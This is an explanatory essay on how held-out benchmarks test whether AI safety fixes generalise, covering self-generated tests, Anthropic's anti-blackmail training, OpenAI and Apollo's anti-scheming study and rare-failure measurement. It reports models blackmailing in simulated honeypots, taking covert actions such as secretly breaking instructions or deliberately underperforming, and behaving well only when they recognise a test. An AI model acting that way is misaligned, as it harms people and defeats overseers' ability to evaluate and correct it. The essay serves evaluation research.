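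Almost none of this carried over when the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks that the team had not worked on. The average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, scores improved on one of the three benchmarks and got worse on the other two.

In all four cases, one of the three unseen benchmarks showed the main improvement. An evaluator who had picked one benchmark at random would have passed each of these narrow methods about a third of the time. If a causal fix passes with probability 0.9, a pass raises the probability that a fix is causal from 0.5 to only about 0.73. An evaluator who required a clear gain on two unseen benchmarks would have rejected all four methods. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the jailbreak gains may be noise, but a second unseen benchmark seems well worth adding.

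### When the system writes its own held-out test

Good benchmarks take time to find, so some systems generate their own. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour and proposes explanations of what triggers it. For each explanation, it generates 20 harmful prompts and 20 similar but harmless ones. It then trains the model on some of them and tests it on others.

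The training and validation prompts come from the same explanations. The out-of-distribution test uses explanations left out of training, and the agent may choose the most complicated or unusual ones. This is a sensible way to make the test differ from the training data, but one automated system writes the prompts, decides which to hold out and develops the fix. Its shared log records which explanations are in the test. The split therefore checks whether the fix extends to other variations the system generated, but not whether it extends to variations the system missed.

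Zhang and colleagues also used outside benchmarks. For sycophancy, the retrained model failed on about 5% of the system's own out-of-distribution prompts. On an established sycophancy benchmark, retraining cut the failure rate from 68% to 42%. This drop confirms that the fix generalises, but the model still fails far more often than the 5% figure would suggest. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the system having written its own test.

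### Training on data that does not resemble the test

Evaluators normally separate the test from the training data by choosing an unusual test. Developers can also do so by training on data unlike an existing test. Anthropic compared the two approaches while trying to stop Claude from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated office work. The test scenarios are honeypots, which give the model both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

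Anthropic now thinks that a gap in its safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of tool use. That training had been sufficient for models that people used mainly for chat, but it did not carry over to agents.

Anthropic tried training the model on similar honeypots in which it behaved well. According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog that summarised the research, this reduced the rate of blackmail only from 22% to 15%. Anthropic then rewrote the same responses to include the model's reasons for its actions, and the rate fell to 3%. The scenarios and final actions were unchanged, so the difference came from the added reasoning.

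That comparison still used training data close to the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a less similar set, called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. In a honeypot, the model must decide what to do. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice data improved the test result as much as training on a honeypot-like set 28 times as large.

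Although the two models scored the same, the score of the model trained to give advice is stronger evidence that the change is general. That model had to apply what it learned in a different role, while the model trained on honeypots could have learned only what to do in honeypots. However, Anthropic says that it "ultimately settled on" the advice data, which suggests that it had tried other data. If the honeypot results guided that choice, they are validation results and probably a little too favourable.

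Anthropic's account, which MarketNews reproduces, later gives some evidence that the distinction matters. Training on artificial honeypots brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

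### Models that recognise a test

Unlike real use, all these benchmarks are tests. If a model can recognise them as such, training may teach it to behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. The fix would then pass every kind of hidden benchmark, even those the developer had never seen.

A benchmark score can improve when a model has only become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Before training, it recognises 20% of the test conversations, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If training does nothing except raise that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, even though the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

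In a September 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained models to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. To check whether the training generalised, they used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, that were unlike the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

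This result is impressive by the usual standards of a held-out test, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising that they might be in an evaluation. The models' written reasoning often mentioned this possibility, and the researchers found causal evidence that awareness of it reduced covert actions. They also trained models that already had hidden goals. This training removed most of the covert behaviour, but further attempts to provoke it still succeeded.

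Awareness of being tested may explain only part of an improvement. An evaluator can try to measure that part by comparing misbehaviour before and after training only in conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. In the invented example, the rate in those conversations would be 10% both before and after training, so the apparent gain would disappear. With real models, this comparison works only if the evaluator can tell when a model suspects a test, and a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

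Chen and colleagues added a related check to their experiments on larger models. A judge rated each conversation from 1, for no sign that the model recognised the audit, to 10, for a model that announced unprompted that it was being tested and gave its reasons. The researchers rejected any retrained model that scored measurably higher than the original. Before retraining, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models averaged 1.000 and 1.002, so they almost never showed signs of recognising the audit. The objection is probably weaker for those models, and for the small ones in the main study, than for systems like o3.

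More realistic tests also help. Chen and colleagues suggest building new evaluations from records of real failures, in a form that is hard for the model to recognise as a test. Realism has to be checked again for each new model, because a newer model may recognise a scenario as a test when its predecessor did not.

### Failures with no benchmark

An evaluator can hold out a benchmark only for a fault that someone knows how to measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this excludes many of the most important faults. Developers cannot safely place a very capable system in dangerous situations just to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the system itself.

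Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear standard for a right answer and on which human judgement is systematically unreliable. Even AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing research with errors that reviewers miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but a mistake about a dangerous system might come to light only after the system is deployed.

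Chen and colleagues reply that their own problem is safer to automate because they can use a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgement, to measure whether a fix works. This is a good answer for well-understood faults such as hallucination, but it is less convincing in general because somebody still has to judge whether the benchmark represents the fault. That judgement can easily be wrong, as in the prompt-injection experiment, where InjecAgent seemed a reasonable stand-in for the whole problem but was not.

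Adding benchmarks helps less if they share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a system is safe but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

The same applies to held-out tests. Suppose an ineffective fix has a 20% chance of passing each of three benchmarks. If the results are independent, it has a 0.8% chance of passing all three. Now suppose the same AI judge marks all three, and there is a 10% chance that the fix has taught the model a style of answer that always fools this judge. The chance of passing all three rises to about 11%, more than 13 times as high. Chen and colleagues' final audits used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so an error in that model could affect the results for every fault they tested.

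Ordinary held-out benchmarks are too small to measure rare failures. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a 200-prompt benchmark has only about a 2% chance of producing it even once. Yet at a million conversations a day, the model would do it about 100 times daily. A fix that halved the rate would be valuable, but no ordinary held-out benchmark could detect the improvement.

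Chen and colleagues propose several ways to extend what developers can measure. One is to train a model on the history of earlier systems to predict which new faults the next system is likely to have, though it may miss faults without precedent. Another is to estimate the probability of rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing automated researchers on completed research projects that the AI has not seen and whose correct conclusions are known. These are all plans for future work.

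Even a measurable fault can return after the test. Anthropic notes that the August study did not check whether its fixes survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer would normally do before release. A developer can check by rerunning the held-out benchmark on the finished model, provided nobody has used the benchmark to guide the training in between.
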